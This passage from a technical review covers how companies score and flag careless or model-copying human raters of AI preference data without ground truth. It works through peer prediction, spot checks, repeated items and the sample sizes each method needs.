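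A 2022 experiment by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic supports the same conclusion. According to Lehmann, the truth serum made no difference to what people reported about their health, well-being and languages. But when the researchers filled in one answer in advance, people scored with the truth serum were slightly less likely to leave it unchanged. Leaving a prefilled answer unchanged is the sort of low effort that a company would want to discourage in its raters.

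### Players who learned to agree

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, tested a version of the original peer prediction method and found that it did harm. They recruited more than 3,000 people online for a game about Halloween. Each group of three or four players visited one of two kinds of house, which gave out two kinds of candy in different proportions. Each player privately received one candy and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each player based on that player's claim and the others'. Groups played 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk to each other but saw a summary of the claims from earlier rounds.

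Players could see the whole payment table. In one of the paper's tables, honest players could expect $0.91 per round, but players would earn $1.50 if everyone always claimed one kind of candy and $1.20 if everyone always claimed the other. Under peer prediction rules like these, most players settled on a claim that didn't depend on which candy they had. Most players who were not paid by peer prediction consistently told the truth.

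The researchers then tried payment tables that removed the reward for unanimous claims. In one, honest players could expect $0.50, while players who all made the same claim got only $0.15. Players stopped making the same claim, but they did not become truthful. The later rules could have the same problem, since a proof that coordination pays no more than honesty doesn't guarantee that people will choose honesty.

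Coordination was easier in the game than it would be in most labeling work, because the same few people met repeatedly and the instructions presented a false claim as perfectly acceptable. Honesty also took no effort, because players only had to name the candy they had. Lehmann points out that this favors ordinary pay, which gives people no reason to work harder when finding the truth takes effort.

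Peer betting, a relative of Baillon's market for yes-or-no questions, has done better on a task that did require effort. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) asked people to identify the correct one of two boxes. People could draw a marble from that box as a clue, but only after doing an extra unpaid task. The researchers fully explained the payments and gave no hint that honesty was the best strategy. People whose pay depended on others' answers did more of these tasks than people on flat pay, but fewer than people paid for picking the correct box. In a separate study, Baillon's original market did not make reports more truthful than flat pay did.

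### How much remains untested

The 2025 revision of Lehmann's review lists 26 ways of rewarding honest reports without ground truth and marks only nine as having experimental evidence. Only three of the 19 truth serums and peer prediction rules on the list have been tried: the Bayesian truth serum, the original peer prediction method and the peer truth serum, which uses only answers. The peer truth serum slightly improved the data in a class where students graded one another and in a survey of online workers.

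The list includes no experimental evidence for the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, correlated agreement or the truth serums for small groups. One forecasting experiment paid some people partly by a version of correlated agreement, but Lehmann notes that every group in it forecast worse than random guessing. The review concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these rules for practical use yet. It also notes that most experiments pay a fixed bonus to the top scorers, which changes the incentives the theorems describe.

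No experiment found so far has paid people by these scores for choosing between two model answers. The closest recent work is the sushi test by Chen and colleagues. Because it used existing rankings, it can show how a score ranks reports, but not how people behave when paid by it. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) offered $5 to the top 10% of participants under a simplified truth serum to encourage careful opinions about fairness, but did not test whether the bonus achieved this. Other recent studies, including the one by Mytsyk and colleagues, apply the scores to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), for example, scores a model's answer by how much it helps predict the answers of others.

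A company could adapt the recognition experiments to preference data by mixing in attention tests, paying some raters by a score and others a flat rate, and comparing how often each group fails the tests. It could also promise a third group score-based pay without scoring them. The experiment would measure how carefully raters work, but not whether they report their real preferences when both answers are reasonable.

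## From a score to a flag: how much data it takes and which errors follow

Most of the guarantees so far concern averages. A rule can give careful raters a higher expected score and still rank many of them below careless ones, because chance can change one person's score by more than care does. In the harm example, careful raters average 0.065 points per item under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule. Someone who marks a random 26% of answers "harmful" without reading them, matching the careful raters' rate, averages 0. If the company scores both against careful peers, the careful rater finishes ahead about 79% of the time after 50 items, 87% after 100 and 99% after 400.

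When a company pays raters for each point they score, luck can even out over months of work. If it wants to flag individual raters, it has to decide from the labels it has, and some of those decisions will be wrong.

### False alarms, misses and cutoffs

The simplest way to turn a score into a flag is to choose a cutoff and flag every rater who scores below it. A false alarm is a careful rater who gets flagged, and a miss is a careless rater who doesn't. Raising the cutoff produces more false alarms and fewer misses. Only more data or a better score can reduce both.

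The percentages above are values of AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random careful rater above a random careless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing scores because it doesn't depend on a cutoff, but it can make a weak score look good. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.8 means that a cutoff with equal error rates misclassifies 28% of each group. Reducing both error rates to 5% requires an AUC of 0.99.

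Even a 5% error rate can be too high when few raters are careless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters are careless, and a check misses 5% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the careful raters. It flags about 48 careless raters and 48 careful ones, so half the flags are wrong. If the check runs every week, a careful rater has a 49% chance of at least one false alarm in 13 weeks.

The best cutoff depends on which error is worse. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, give the example of a teacher who thinks failing a borderline student who should have passed is worse than passing one who should have failed. That teacher would set a lower cutoff and accept more misses.

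### How well scores track quality

Burrell and Schoenebeck define measurement integrity as how closely the rewards people actually receive follow the quality of their reports. They distinguish this from rewards that are fair only on average. For example, a student who deserves a B has reason to complain about a lottery that gives an A 80% of the time and an F otherwise, whatever the average grade.

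The researchers tested several scores on simulated classes of 500 students who graded one another's work from 0 to 10. Each student graded four submissions per assignment, and the students differed in effort and leniency. Because they had created the true grades, the researchers could compare each student's score with the size of that student's errors.

Scoring students simply by the distance between their grade and the average of the four grades for the same work did well. Correlated agreement did worse than plain output agreement. Only two of the peer prediction scores generally beat output agreement, and both used a statistical model of grading that estimated each student's leniency. The same few scores also did best in real data from four semesters of an algorithms course, although those results were much noisier.

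The scores that tracked quality best were also easy to game. Under the simple average-based score, students could improve their rank by moving every grade toward the usual one. One score that used a grading model gave almost no reward for this or any other strategy the researchers tried, though it was somewhat less accurate. A company checking old labels may therefore prefer a different score than a company that announces its scoring rule in advance.

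Quality of work is also easier to measure than effort, since a careless grader can be lucky. In another simulation, each of 100 students gave 40 grades. In a typical run, the most accurate score ranked about 65% of student pairs correctly by effort. Most of the mistakes probably involved students with similar effort, because the same score separated clearly different levels of effort well. A preference label probably carries less information than a grade from 0 to 10, so 40 preference labels would likely do worse.

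In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) express a score's performance as the share of items a company would have to check against the truth to do equally well. They simulated 50 raters who each labeled 50 items, with five raters per item, using error rates from a real task with four possible labels. When raters put in 60% of full effort, output agreement did better than checking 60% of the items, and correlated agreement did slightly worse than checking 50%.

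These results favor output agreement because the four labels were about equally common and the simulated raters reported honestly, so nobody gained by always giving a popular answer. Correlated agreement improved as each rater labeled more items, because it relies on an estimate of which labels tend to occur together. All the scores did poorly when everyone made little effort, because the peers' labels were then mostly noise.

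A company can run a similar test without correct labels. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing some of a rater's labels with random ones, recalculating the score and comparing the drop with the spread of scores across raters. If randomizing a fifth of the labels barely changes where a rater falls in that spread, the score cannot detect that much guessing. Because the test simulates low effort with random labels, it reveals little about raters who follow a rule.

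### How many labels an expert must check

Liu and colleagues work out how much data a company needs to judge the rater described earlier, who treats a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If an expert labels the same pairs, the probability that the rater and the expert agree on a pair is

(1 + cη)/2

The number c measures how clear-cut the pairs are. If p is the chance that a careful rater picks the first answer in a pair and q is the chance that the expert does, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½) over the pairs. It is 1 if careful raters and the expert always make the same choice, and 0 if every pair is a toss-up. A c of 0.3 could mean that 30% of the pairs have an obvious winner and the rest are toss-ups. It could also mean that every pair splits both careful raters and experts about 77 to 23, with both groups favoring the same answer.

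With c = 0.3, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert on 65% of pairs, a rater who guesses on half the items agrees on 57.5%, and one who always guesses agrees on 50%. To separate two agreement rates a and b with 5% errors in each direction, the expert must check about

n = [1.645 × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

pairs. Telling full effort from half effort takes about 450. The company would flag anyone who agrees with the expert on fewer than 276 of them. Telling full effort from pure guessing takes about 115.

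Close calls lower c, which increases the number of pairs needed. The gap between the two agreement rates is proportional to c, while the random variation hardly changes, so halving c roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Small lapses also take many pairs to detect. With c = 0.3, telling a fully careful rater from one who guesses on 20% of items takes about 2,800 pairs.

Liu and colleagues estimated how many of a rater's labels an expert would have to check in four real datasets. They calculated the lowest error that any test could achieve, even one that used the exact share of the population preferring each response in a pair. For the PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra datasets, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels before the two error rates could reach a reasonable level. Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner, required far fewer. The researchers took some of the population shares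 from reward models, so the estimates depend on how accurate those models are. A company that doesn't know the shares would need to check more labels.

Many raters never produce that much work. The median Community Alignment rater made 67 comparisons, too few to separate even pure guessing from full effort at c = 0.3. A company can raise c by checking only clear-cut pairs, but the model assumes that a rater is equally careful on all pairs. A rater who reads carefully except when the answer looks close, and then guesses, would pass the check.

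The company also has to know c, because the formula contains only the product of c and η. A fully careful rater with c = 0.15 agrees with the expert on 57.5% of pairs, the same rate as a rater with c = 0.3 who guesses half the time. A rater's c can be low because the rater received harder pairs or because the rater's taste differs from the expert's.

Using another rater in place of the expert saves money but adds noise. If the peer is careful on only 80% of the items, the effective value of c falls from 0.3 to 0.24, and telling full effort from half effort takes about 725 shared pairs instead of 450. The peer's labels cost nothing extra if the company has already collected them, but most preference datasets have too little overlap between raters.

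### Asking the same question twice

A self-consistency check repeats some items and counts how often a rater makes the same choice both times. It doesn't compare raters with each other, so a careful rater with unusual tastes can score as well as anyone else.

Even careful people sometimes change their minds. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a careful rater gives a different answer on the repeat with probability δ/2, while a guesser does so half the time. The probability of a match is then

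½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.2, a fully careful rater matches on 90% of repeats, and a rater who guesses half the time matches on 70%. About 40 repeats are enough to tell them apart. If the company flags anyone with eight or more mismatches in 40 repeats, it flags 4.2% of fully careful raters and misses 5.5% of those who guess half the time.

| Checked items needed for 5% errors each way | Full effort or half effort? | Full effort or guessing? |
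|---|---|---|
| Expert check, c = 0.6 | 90 | 25 |
| Expert check, c = 0.3 | 450 | 115 |
| Expert check, c = 0.15 | 1,900 | 475 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.2 | 40 | 11 |

Repeated items give more information than an expert check whenever 1 − δ is larger than c. With c = 0.3, careful raters would have to contradict themselves on more than 35% of repeats before the expert check gave more information. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small but do not measure it in real raters. It is probably larger on pairs that a rater finds close, and a company that sets its cutoff for δ = 0.2 would then flag honest raters for answering those pairs inconsistently.

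The formula also assumes that a rater who reads an item the first time reads it again on the repeat. If attention on the repeat is instead independent of attention the first time, a half-effort rater reads both times on only a quarter of the repeats and matches on 60% of all repeats. About 20 repeats would then be enough. Memory increases the number needed, since a rater who recognizes a repeated pair can enter the earlier random choice again.

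This check's biggest weakness is that it misses raters who follow a fixed rule. A rater who always chooses the longer answer matches on every repeat, compared with 90% for a careful rater. Raters who copy a language model can be just as consistent. The company could treat a perfect record as suspicious, because a careful rater with δ = 0.2 has only a 1.5% chance of matching on all 40 repeats. But this would also flag careful raters with firm preferences or good memories.

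Swapping the two answers when a comparison is repeated exposes a rater who always picks the left side, because that rater then chooses a different answer each time. Like shuffling, swapping cannot detect a rater who always picks the longer answer. To detect that, a company has to compare the rater's choices with the lengths of the answers, but a careful rater may also choose longer answers because they like detail.

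Repeating 40 pairs adds 4% to the workload of a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, but it would add 60% for the median rater in Community Alignment.

### The fewest items a fair score can use

Peer prediction scores can be fair on average with little data. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) looked for scores whose expected value exactly equals a measure of the information two raters share, however their labels are related. Like mutual information, this measure must be zero when the labels are unrelated and must not rise when a rater distorts their reports.

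They proved that with a fixed number of three or fewer shared items, the only such score gives everyone zero. With two possible labels and four or five shared items, there is exactly one, apart from changes of scale. It is determinant mutual information, which Kong had proposed earlier:

16 × [P(A,A) × P(B,B) − P(A,B) × P(B,A)]²

P(A,B) is the probability that one rater chooses A and the other chooses B on the same item. With six items, other scores become possible. A score can also use fewer than three items on average if the number of items varies from rater to rater, but some raters must then label many more.

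A company needs far more data than these minimums to judge an individual rater. Suppose two careful raters agree on 65% of preference pairs and have both rated the same four pairs. To estimate the score, the company splits the four pairs into two halves of two. A half counts as +1 if the raters agree on both pairs, choosing A in one and B in the other. It counts as −1 if they disagree on both pairs and each rater chooses A once and B once. Any other result counts as 0. The company then multiplies the two halves' values to get the estimate.

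| Score from four shared pairs | Positive | Zero | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater, careful peer | 4.8% | 92.6% | 2.6% |
| Coin flipper, careful peer | 3.1% | 93.8% | 3.1% |

The careful rater has the higher average, as the theorem implies, but both raters nearly always score zero. Aznag and colleagues also derive the lowest-variance estimator of this score for any fixed number of items. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, an earlier estimator was so noisy that it performed poorly despite its strong guarantees.

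### Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one

Some preference labels come from ordinary users. ChatGPT users, for instance, sometimes see two responses to their own question and are asked which is better. OpenAI doesn't control the questions, so it cannot mix in gold questions or repeats.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while users who click at random should choose it half the time. If careful users prefer the stronger model's response on a share μ of questions, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

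½ + η(μ − ½)

This is the same formula as for an expert check, with the stronger model in place of the expert and c equal to 2μ − 1. The company doesn't have to read the individual questions or responses.

Cai and Li estimate attentiveness much as Dawid and Skene estimate error rates, by alternately updating their estimates of how attentive each user is likely to be and how attentiveness varies among users. A company can then keep a user's labels only if there is at least a 95% probability that the user's attentiveness exceeds a chosen level.

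The company also needs to know μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or only 20% attentive with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons labeled by experts. An estimate from so few could be off by more than ten percentage points, which would affect the cutoff more than the ranking of users.

The main experiments simulated 400 users with 50 labels each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and coin flips decided the rest. A language model was then trained either on all the labels or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points in all four main comparisons.

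The benefit depended on the gap between the two models that wrote the responses:

| Share of questions on which the stronger model wins (μ) | All labels | Filtered by the method | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, attentive and careless users choose each one half the time, so the method can't distinguish them. Even with a moderate gap between the models, it misclassifies many users. With μ = 0.74 and 50 labels per user, separating fully attentive users from half-attentive ones would misclassify about 18% of each group. Reducing that to 5% would take about 160 labels per user.

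The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, but real users may not. Someone who always picks the longer response will look attentive if the stronger model writes longer responses, while a user who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's style will look careless.

### What to do with a flag

A flag can lead to anything from a small change in the weight of a rater's labels to the loss of the rater's job. The more harm a wrong decision would do, the more evidence the company needs.

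Giving a rater's labels less weight is the mildest response, and the rater may never notice it. If a company pools labels on close pairs from many raters and halves the weight of one careful rater, it loses only about a quarter of what that rater's labels added. Half weight is right for someone who guesses half the time. At full weight, that person's labels would add almost nothing to the pooled result, because the noise from the guesses cancels the benefit of the careful labels. Mistakenly reducing one rater's weight does little harm, but a score that systematically marks down people who share certain tastes would shift the dataset away from those tastes.

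Rechecking flagged raters takes more work but makes the stronger responses safer. Suppose the 50 careless raters among the 1,000 from before guess half the time. If a check using 40 repeats per rater misses 5% of careless raters and wrongly flags 5% of careful ones, the company flags about 95 people. Having an expert check 450 labels from each of them takes about 43,000 expert judgments, compared with 450,000 for everyone. If the expert check has the same error rates, about 45 of the 50 careless raters fail both checks, along with only two or three careful ones. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a careful rater who finds most pairs close could fail both for the same reason.

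Withholding pay punishes careful raters for bad luck and can change how everyone works. As in the two-item example from the harm task, always giving the same label can be the safest way to avoid a low score. A bonus for high scores does less damage, since an unlucky rater loses only the extra money. Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 raters with 50 items each and paid a bonus to anyone whose score beat a 75th-percentile cutoff. With their stochastically dominant scores, this bonus could produce the same effort for less money than the cheapest scheme that paid in proportion to a score, especially when the target effort was high.

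Liu and colleagues find instead that additional checks help more when pay rises steadily with measured agreement than when there is a single bonus. In their model, raters can choose any level of effort, and the company does worse than it would if it could observe effort directly. Checking 100 times as many items cuts this shortfall by a factor of about 100 with steadily rising pay, but only by a factor of about 10 to 15 with a single bonus. This result concerns how fast each scheme improves with more data, so a bonus could still be cheaper when the company checks only a few dozen items.

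A company without enough data to judge individual raters can still adjust pay for the whole group. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) estimates raters' average accuracy from how often they match. As in the harm example, a match rate of 68% implies 80% accuracy if all raters are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. The company can try different bonuses and see which ones raise accuracy enough to justify the cost. This method works only for items that have correct answers, and the company cannot use it to tell who is responsible when accuracy falls.

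When a company removes raters, it loses all their future labels, including those of careful people removed by mistake. Cai and Li found that the best share of users to keep depended on how many were careless. When most were attentive, dropping the lowest 20% worked best, and stricter filtering left too little data to train on. A later check can still catch a careless rater who was kept, but mistaken removals are hard to discover because the removed raters produce no more labels to check.

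## Raters who coordinate, copy a language model or want to sway the result

Most of the proofs so far assume that the other raters are honest, and show that honesty is then in a rater's interest.

Uninformative equilibria always exist alongside the truthful one. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites earlier proofs of this. If the other raters' reports have nothing to do with what they read, careful reading can't help anyone match or predict those reports. The newer rules pay raters less in these equilibria than for honesty, but once a group is in one, no rater gains by being the only one to leave.

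Scores also can't detect a group that swaps all its labels. Suppose a faulty button in the harm example records "harmful" when raters mean "not harmful", and the reverse. The labels then look like those of honest raters on a task where 90% of the answers are harmful. A company that knows most answers are harmless would notice. It couldn't notice this way with shuffled preference pairs, because each position wins half the time whether raters pick the better answer or the worse one. A single attention test would reveal the swap, because the whole group would choose the irrelevant answer. Raters have little reason to swap labels on purpose, since swapping takes as much reading as answering honestly and earns the same score.

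### A shortcut that every rater can see

Raters cause a more serious problem when they all answer an easier question than the one the company asked. Rules such as correlated agreement give no reward for labels that are unrelated to the item. According to Gao and colleagues, the proofs that honesty earns the highest reward under these rules assume that a rater can learn only the careful judgment the company wants. But anyone who glances at an essay can also see its length, its formatting and how many grammatical errors it has. These features may be unrelated to quality, but every rater sees the same ones.

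Suppose all the raters pick the longer of two answers shown in random order, and length has nothing to do with quality. Any two raters always agree when they judge the same pair, and their choices on different pairs match half the time, so the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule gives each rater 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 points per pair. Careful raters who choose the better answer 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs and get only 0.18. If one of the length-pickers started reading carefully, that rater's expected score would fall to 0.

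Gao and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this problem if it uses only raters' reports and has no information about how their signals are related. Any rule that can elicit careful judgments can also elicit a shortcut with the same statistical pattern. Both earn the same score, but the shortcut saves the effort of reading, so every rater is better off using it. Such a shortcut can exist for any rule, but the theorem doesn't show that one exists for every task. For example, a cue that raters perceive differently might earn them a lower score than careful reading.

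### Spot checks with and without peer scores

One remedy is to compare some reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who regrades a few essays. The company could score the remaining reports by peer prediction or pay a flat rate for them. Gao and colleagues show that paying a flat rate requires no more checks than peer prediction and usually gives a stronger guarantee.

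Suppose the company scores checked pairs by the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, using as the peer an expert who is as accurate as a careful rater. A careful rater then earns 0.18 points on average per checked pair, and someone who judges by length earns 0 on average. Suppose also that the effort of reading a pair is as unwelcome to a rater as losing 0.03 points.

If raters get flat pay for unchecked pairs, reading is worthwhile when the chance of a check times 0.18 exceeds 0.03, so checking just over one pair in six is enough. Honesty is then each rater's best choice whatever the others do.

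With peer scores for unchecked pairs, careful raters get 0.18 on every pair, or 0.15 after subtracting 0.03 for effort. A group that rates by length gets 0.50 on each unchecked pair. The company must check 70% of pairs before the group earns as little as careful raters do. Raising all the scores in proportion hardly helps, because the group's scores rise too. Even if reading took no effort, the company would have to check 64%.

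The theorem behind this comparison requires that, when there are no checks and reading takes no effort, using the shortcut is an equilibrium that rewards raters more than honesty does. Gao and colleagues show that this holds for many rules, including output agreement, correlated agreement and the truth serums for small groups, if the shortcut assigns all labels equally often. They count only the cost of the checks, assuming that rewards such as grades or points cost nothing, but a company that pays raters money has to count both the checks and the payments.

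An earlier paper by the same researchers reports that flat pay with spot checks worked well over three years in a large class where students graded each other. But grades have a clearer standard than preferences. Spot checks encourage careful work only if careful judgments match the expert's more closely than a shortcut does. If the expert likes long answers, a rater who just picks the longer one will often pass the checks.

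Checking often enough to motivate raters may still produce too few checks to judge an individual rater. Checking one comparison in six would cover about 11 of the median Community Alignment rater's 67 comparisons, but distinguishing careful work from guessing can take over 100 checked comparisons.

### Three answers to the shortcut problem

Raters who never meet may not settle on the same shortcut. The theorem compares payments across equilibria but doesn't predict which one people will reach. However, players in the Halloween game coordinated without talking to each other, and raters might need less practice than those players had to coordinate on a cue as obvious as length.

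Another approach uses a small number of checks to give every rater a reason to be honest. In a design by de Alfaro and colleagues that Gao and colleagues describe, raters form a tree. Trusted evaluators check the raters at the top, which gives them a reason to be honest. The next layer's pay depends on agreement with the top layer, so its members should be honest too, and so on down the tree. If each rater served as the peer for ten others in the layer below, checking ten people could support three layers with 1,110 raters in total. The argument requires all raters to know their own layer and to trust that everyone above them is honest. The design avoids the usual impossibility results because it treats raters differently depending on their layer.

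A third approach is to measure the shortcut and give no credit for it. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed in 2018 that raters report both their careful judgment and the shortcut, according to *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The score then counts only the information that two judgments share beyond the shortcut.

Lu and colleagues apply the idea to written reviews of research papers, without asking reviewers for anything extra. They score each review by using a language model to estimate how much it helps predict another review of the same paper, beyond what the abstract already reveals. When they replaced a human review with one written by GPT-4, the average score fell, and it fell further with one written by GPT-3.5. These drops were larger when the score took the abstract into account. A preference label has no text to compare,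 but a company can use a language model in a different way to measure the shortcut.

### Language models as the cheap signal

Raters who have never met can give matching labels without agreeing on a shortcut, because pasting the same pair of responses into the same chatbot usually produces the same choice. Unlike choosing by length, this often gives a good answer, so the copied labels often match those of careful raters too.

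Suppose a model's usual choice is the better answer on 80% of pairs, and the model gives that choice with 90% probability each time someone asks. Two raters who copy it agree on 82% of pairs, so the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule gives them 0.32 points per pair, compared with 0.18 for careful raters.

The Bayesian truth serum doesn't necessarily help against raters who copy a language model. In a very large group where everyone copies the model and forecasts the others' answers accordingly, the average information score is 0.15, compared with 0.13 in a group of careful raters. Prelec's proof that honesty gives the highest average applies only to groups whose members each have one signal to report, and these raters can replace their own signal with the model's.

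Estimates of how many paid workers use language models come mostly from writing tasks. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used one to summarize text. Later that year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) estimated about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the figure by about half.

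More recent figures vary widely:

- *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed the keystrokes of 928 participants on the platform Prolific between May and July 2025. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9% submitted text that appeared to come from an AI tool or another outside source.
- Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2025 paper in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.
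- In their own survey, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers about written answers they had collected from crowd workers. Of the 100 with relevant experience, 44 had noticed workers using language models.

The last figure refers to researchers who had noticed it, not to workers, and some of the other researchers may have missed it. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it.

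None of these studies measured how often raters copy a model's choice between two answers. Copying would save a lot of reading when the answers are long, but on short ones it might take longer than judging them. It would also be harder to detect. The researchers in the 2026 survey relied mainly on an artificial writing style and unusually fast work as signs of copying, but a click has no writing style and a rater can wait before clicking.

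In the keystroke study, participants suspected of cheating did up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the others, although their questionnaire answers were less consistent. A company that tested only for correct answers could end up favoring people who copy.

### Scoring only what the model's labels don't explain

Zhang, Pang and colleagues adapt correlated agreement so that raters get little credit for agreement that a language model could have produced. The company needs the model's own labels for the items, or at least for a sample of them. It then takes three steps:

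1. Sort the items into groups by the model's label. For preference pairs, one group contains all the pairs where the model chose A.
2. Calculate each rater's correlated agreement within each group, so that the model gave the same label to the shared item and to the different item used for the deduction.
3. Average the groups' scores in proportion to the size of each group.

If two raters copy exactly the labels that the company has, they give the same label to every item in a group. They therefore agree as often on different items as on the same item, so they score 0. Careful raters still earn points when they disagree with the model on the same items.

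The score measures the information that two raters' labels X and Y share once the model's label Z is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(z) Σ |P(x, y | z) − P(x | z)P(y | z)|

The first sum runs over the model's labels and the second over all combinations of the raters' labels. As with ordinary correlated agreement, the expected score of honest raters is half this total.

In practice, the company's labels won't exactly match the copied ones, because a model can answer differently when asked again. The table continues the example in which the model's usual choice is right 80% of the time. It compares a model that always makes that choice with one that makes it 90% of the time.

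| Expected score per pair | Always repeats: ordinary | Always repeats: adjusted | Varies: ordinary | Varies: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Copier and careful rater | 0.18 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

When the model's answers vary, using the company's labels removes only part of the agreement between copiers, so two copiers still score almost as high as two careful raters.

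### The assumption that failed and the one that mostly held

Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove two guarantees, which need different assumptions about how much of the copiers' agreement the company's labels explain.

The stronger guarantee covers every way of cheating, including reading an item carefully and then blending one's own judgment with a chatbot's. It requires that, once the company's labels are known, a copied label adds almost no information about the correct answer and two copied labels are almost unrelated. Otherwise, raters who blend may score higher than honest ones. In one example from the paper, they do so by giving a label only when their own judgment and the low-effort signal both point to it.

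The weaker guarantee covers raters who cheat in simpler ways, answering some items honestly and clicking at random or copying a model on the rest. It assumes only that, once the company's labels are known, two careful raters' answers still share more information than two copiers' answers do, and more than a copier's answers share with a careful rater's. The example with varying answers satisfies this assumption but not the stronger one.

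To test the assumptions, the researchers used 3,459 social media comments that workers had labeled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and the 10,461 preference pairs in MultiPref. Five language models labeled each item three times, so that one set of labels could stand in for the company's and the others for the copiers'.

The strong assumption failed because two copiers still had more in common than random reporting would produce, even when all the labels came from the same model, and so did a copier and a human rater. The company therefore can't rely on this score to catch people who mix their own judgment with a model's.

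As long as the company used the same model as the copiers, the weaker assumption held in every comparison except the one with GPT-4 on the preference pairs. Given one set of GPT-4 labels, two further sets of GPT-4 labels shared 0.256 units of information, while two people's labels shared 0.225. GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models, so the assumption failed for the model that a rater looking for good answers would be most likely to copy.

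### How well the score found simulated cheats

Nobody knows which raters in these datasets cheated, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues treated the original raters as careful and replaced some of them with simulated cheats. The main experiment on preference pairs used three kinds of cheat, each making up as much as 20% of the raters. The first kind copied GPT-4, the second drew labels at random in proportion to how common each label was, and the third gave the most common label 90% of the time and guessed on the rest. They tried many mixes and compared the scores by AUC.

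| Score | Average AUC | AUC that the worst tenth of mixes did not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted correlated agreement | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Agreement with peers that differs from the model's label | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Output agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |

These figures are from the June 2025 preprint. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, published the paper that year as *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*.

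An AUC below 0.5 means that a score usually ranks cheats above the original raters. All four of the other scores fell below 0.5 in the worst tenth of mixes, so a company that used one of them to dismiss raters could have dismissed mostly careful people. The adjusted score was much safer, but an AUC of 0.85 still means misclassifying about 23% of each group if the scores are bell-shaped and the error rates are equal.

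The adjusted score worked even though GPT-4 had failed the weaker assumption, probably because copiers were never more than a fifth of the raters and so were scored mostly against people's own answers. If most raters copied GPT-4, they would be scored mainly against each other and could score higher than careful raters.

The adjusted score also lost its advantage when the cheats copied one of the other four models. On the preference pairs, Dawid-Skene reached an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.97, and the adjusted score reached 0.91 to 0.93. The weaker models' choices were less like people's, so raters who copied them stood out. GPT-4's labels were harder to spot because they shared more information with a human rater's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other.

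The company doesn't need the model's label for every item. Labels for half the items were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of the dataset and model combinations the researchers tried, and labels for 20% were sometimes enough.

The method requires a guess about which model raters are copying. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest calculating a separate score for each likely model and keeping the lowest. A copier should score badly for at least one model, while a careful rater should score reasonably well for all of them. If every copier used a different model, their labels would agree less, and older methods such as Dawid-Skene could find them.

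### Whether people still agree in ways that models don't

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and raters can now copy much stronger ones. The researchers concluded that human raters agreed with one another in ways that none of the five models reproduced, but the exception for GPT-4 already made that conclusion doubtful for preference pairs.

A better model leaves less human agreement for the score to measure. In the example where the model always repeats itself, two careful raters have an adjusted score of 0.12 if the model is right on 80% of pairs, but only 0.03 if it is right on 95%. Copiers score 0 in both cases, so the company needs many more pairs to tell them from careful raters when the model is better. If the model were always right, careful raters would also score 0, because they would differ from it only through their own separate mistakes.

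That calculation assumes each pair has a correct answer. When the task asks for personal taste, people may share preferences that even a very capable model doesn't reproduce. But a model could learn those preferences from the data raters provide. It is an empirical question whether people still share enough preferences that current models can't predict, and the answer probably differs between coding problems and jokes.

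A company could repeat the test with its own task and a current model. It would need two human labels for each pair and three separate sets of labels from the model. The human raters would have to work where they couldn't consult a chatbot, or the company might count copied labels as human ones. Zhang, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original raters in their data may have cheated.

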